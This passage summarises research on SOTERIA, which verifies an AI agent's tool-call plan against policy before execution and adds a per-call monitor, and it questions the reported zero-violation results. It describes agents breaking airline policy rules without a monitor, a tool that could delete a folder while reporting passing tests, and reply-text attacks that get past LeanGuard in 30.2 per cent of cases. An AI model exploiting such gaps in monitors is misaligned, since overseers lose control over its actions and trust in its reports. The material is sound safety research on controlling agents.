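*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) checks a whole plan before the agent makes its first tool call. The agent writes the plan as a set of steps with conditions for moving between them. A verifier then checks that every call meets its tool's requirements, that the plan can't get stuck and that every path through it obeys the policy. For example, before an airline agent cancels a booking, it must confirm that none of the booking's flights has departed. If the verifier finds a fault, the agent revises the plan, up to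 eight times.

The agent may still depart from its plan, so a monitor also checks each call. In an airline test with the model GPT-5.4-mini, the agent committed 12 rule violations over 50 tasks with verified plans but no monitor, and none once the monitor was added. Across 207 tasks and four language models, He and colleagues report no violations, while the best competing method followed the rules in 93 per cent of tasks in its best test.

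A working monitor was almost certain to get that perfect score, because it blocks any call that would break one of the formal rules and the researchers counted violations of those same rules. They also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results.

The share of tasks completed without a violation is more informative. With Claude Opus 4.6, it was 88 per cent on the airline tasks and 90.4 per cent on retail tasks, compared with 56 and 46.5 per cent for the best alternative. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) reports a persistent gap between safety and capability in agents whose calls a verifier checks, so a verified plan that specifies what the agent should do after a refusal may be worth the extra work. On a harder set of tasks that included file management, however, the four models completed only 9.3 to 18.6 per cent.

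He and colleagues assume that each tool's contract is true. Their monitor stops the run if a tool returns a result that contradicts its contract, but a side effect may not appear in the result. For example, a "run tests" tool could delete the folder and still report that every test passed.

None of these gates controls what people do with the agent's replies. In LeanGuard's customer-service and travel tests, attacks whose harm lay in the text of the reply still succeeded in 30.2 per cent of cases, compared with 41.0 per cent without the gate. A designer could add "send a reply" to the model as a tool, but listing its effects would require a bound on what the reader does next.
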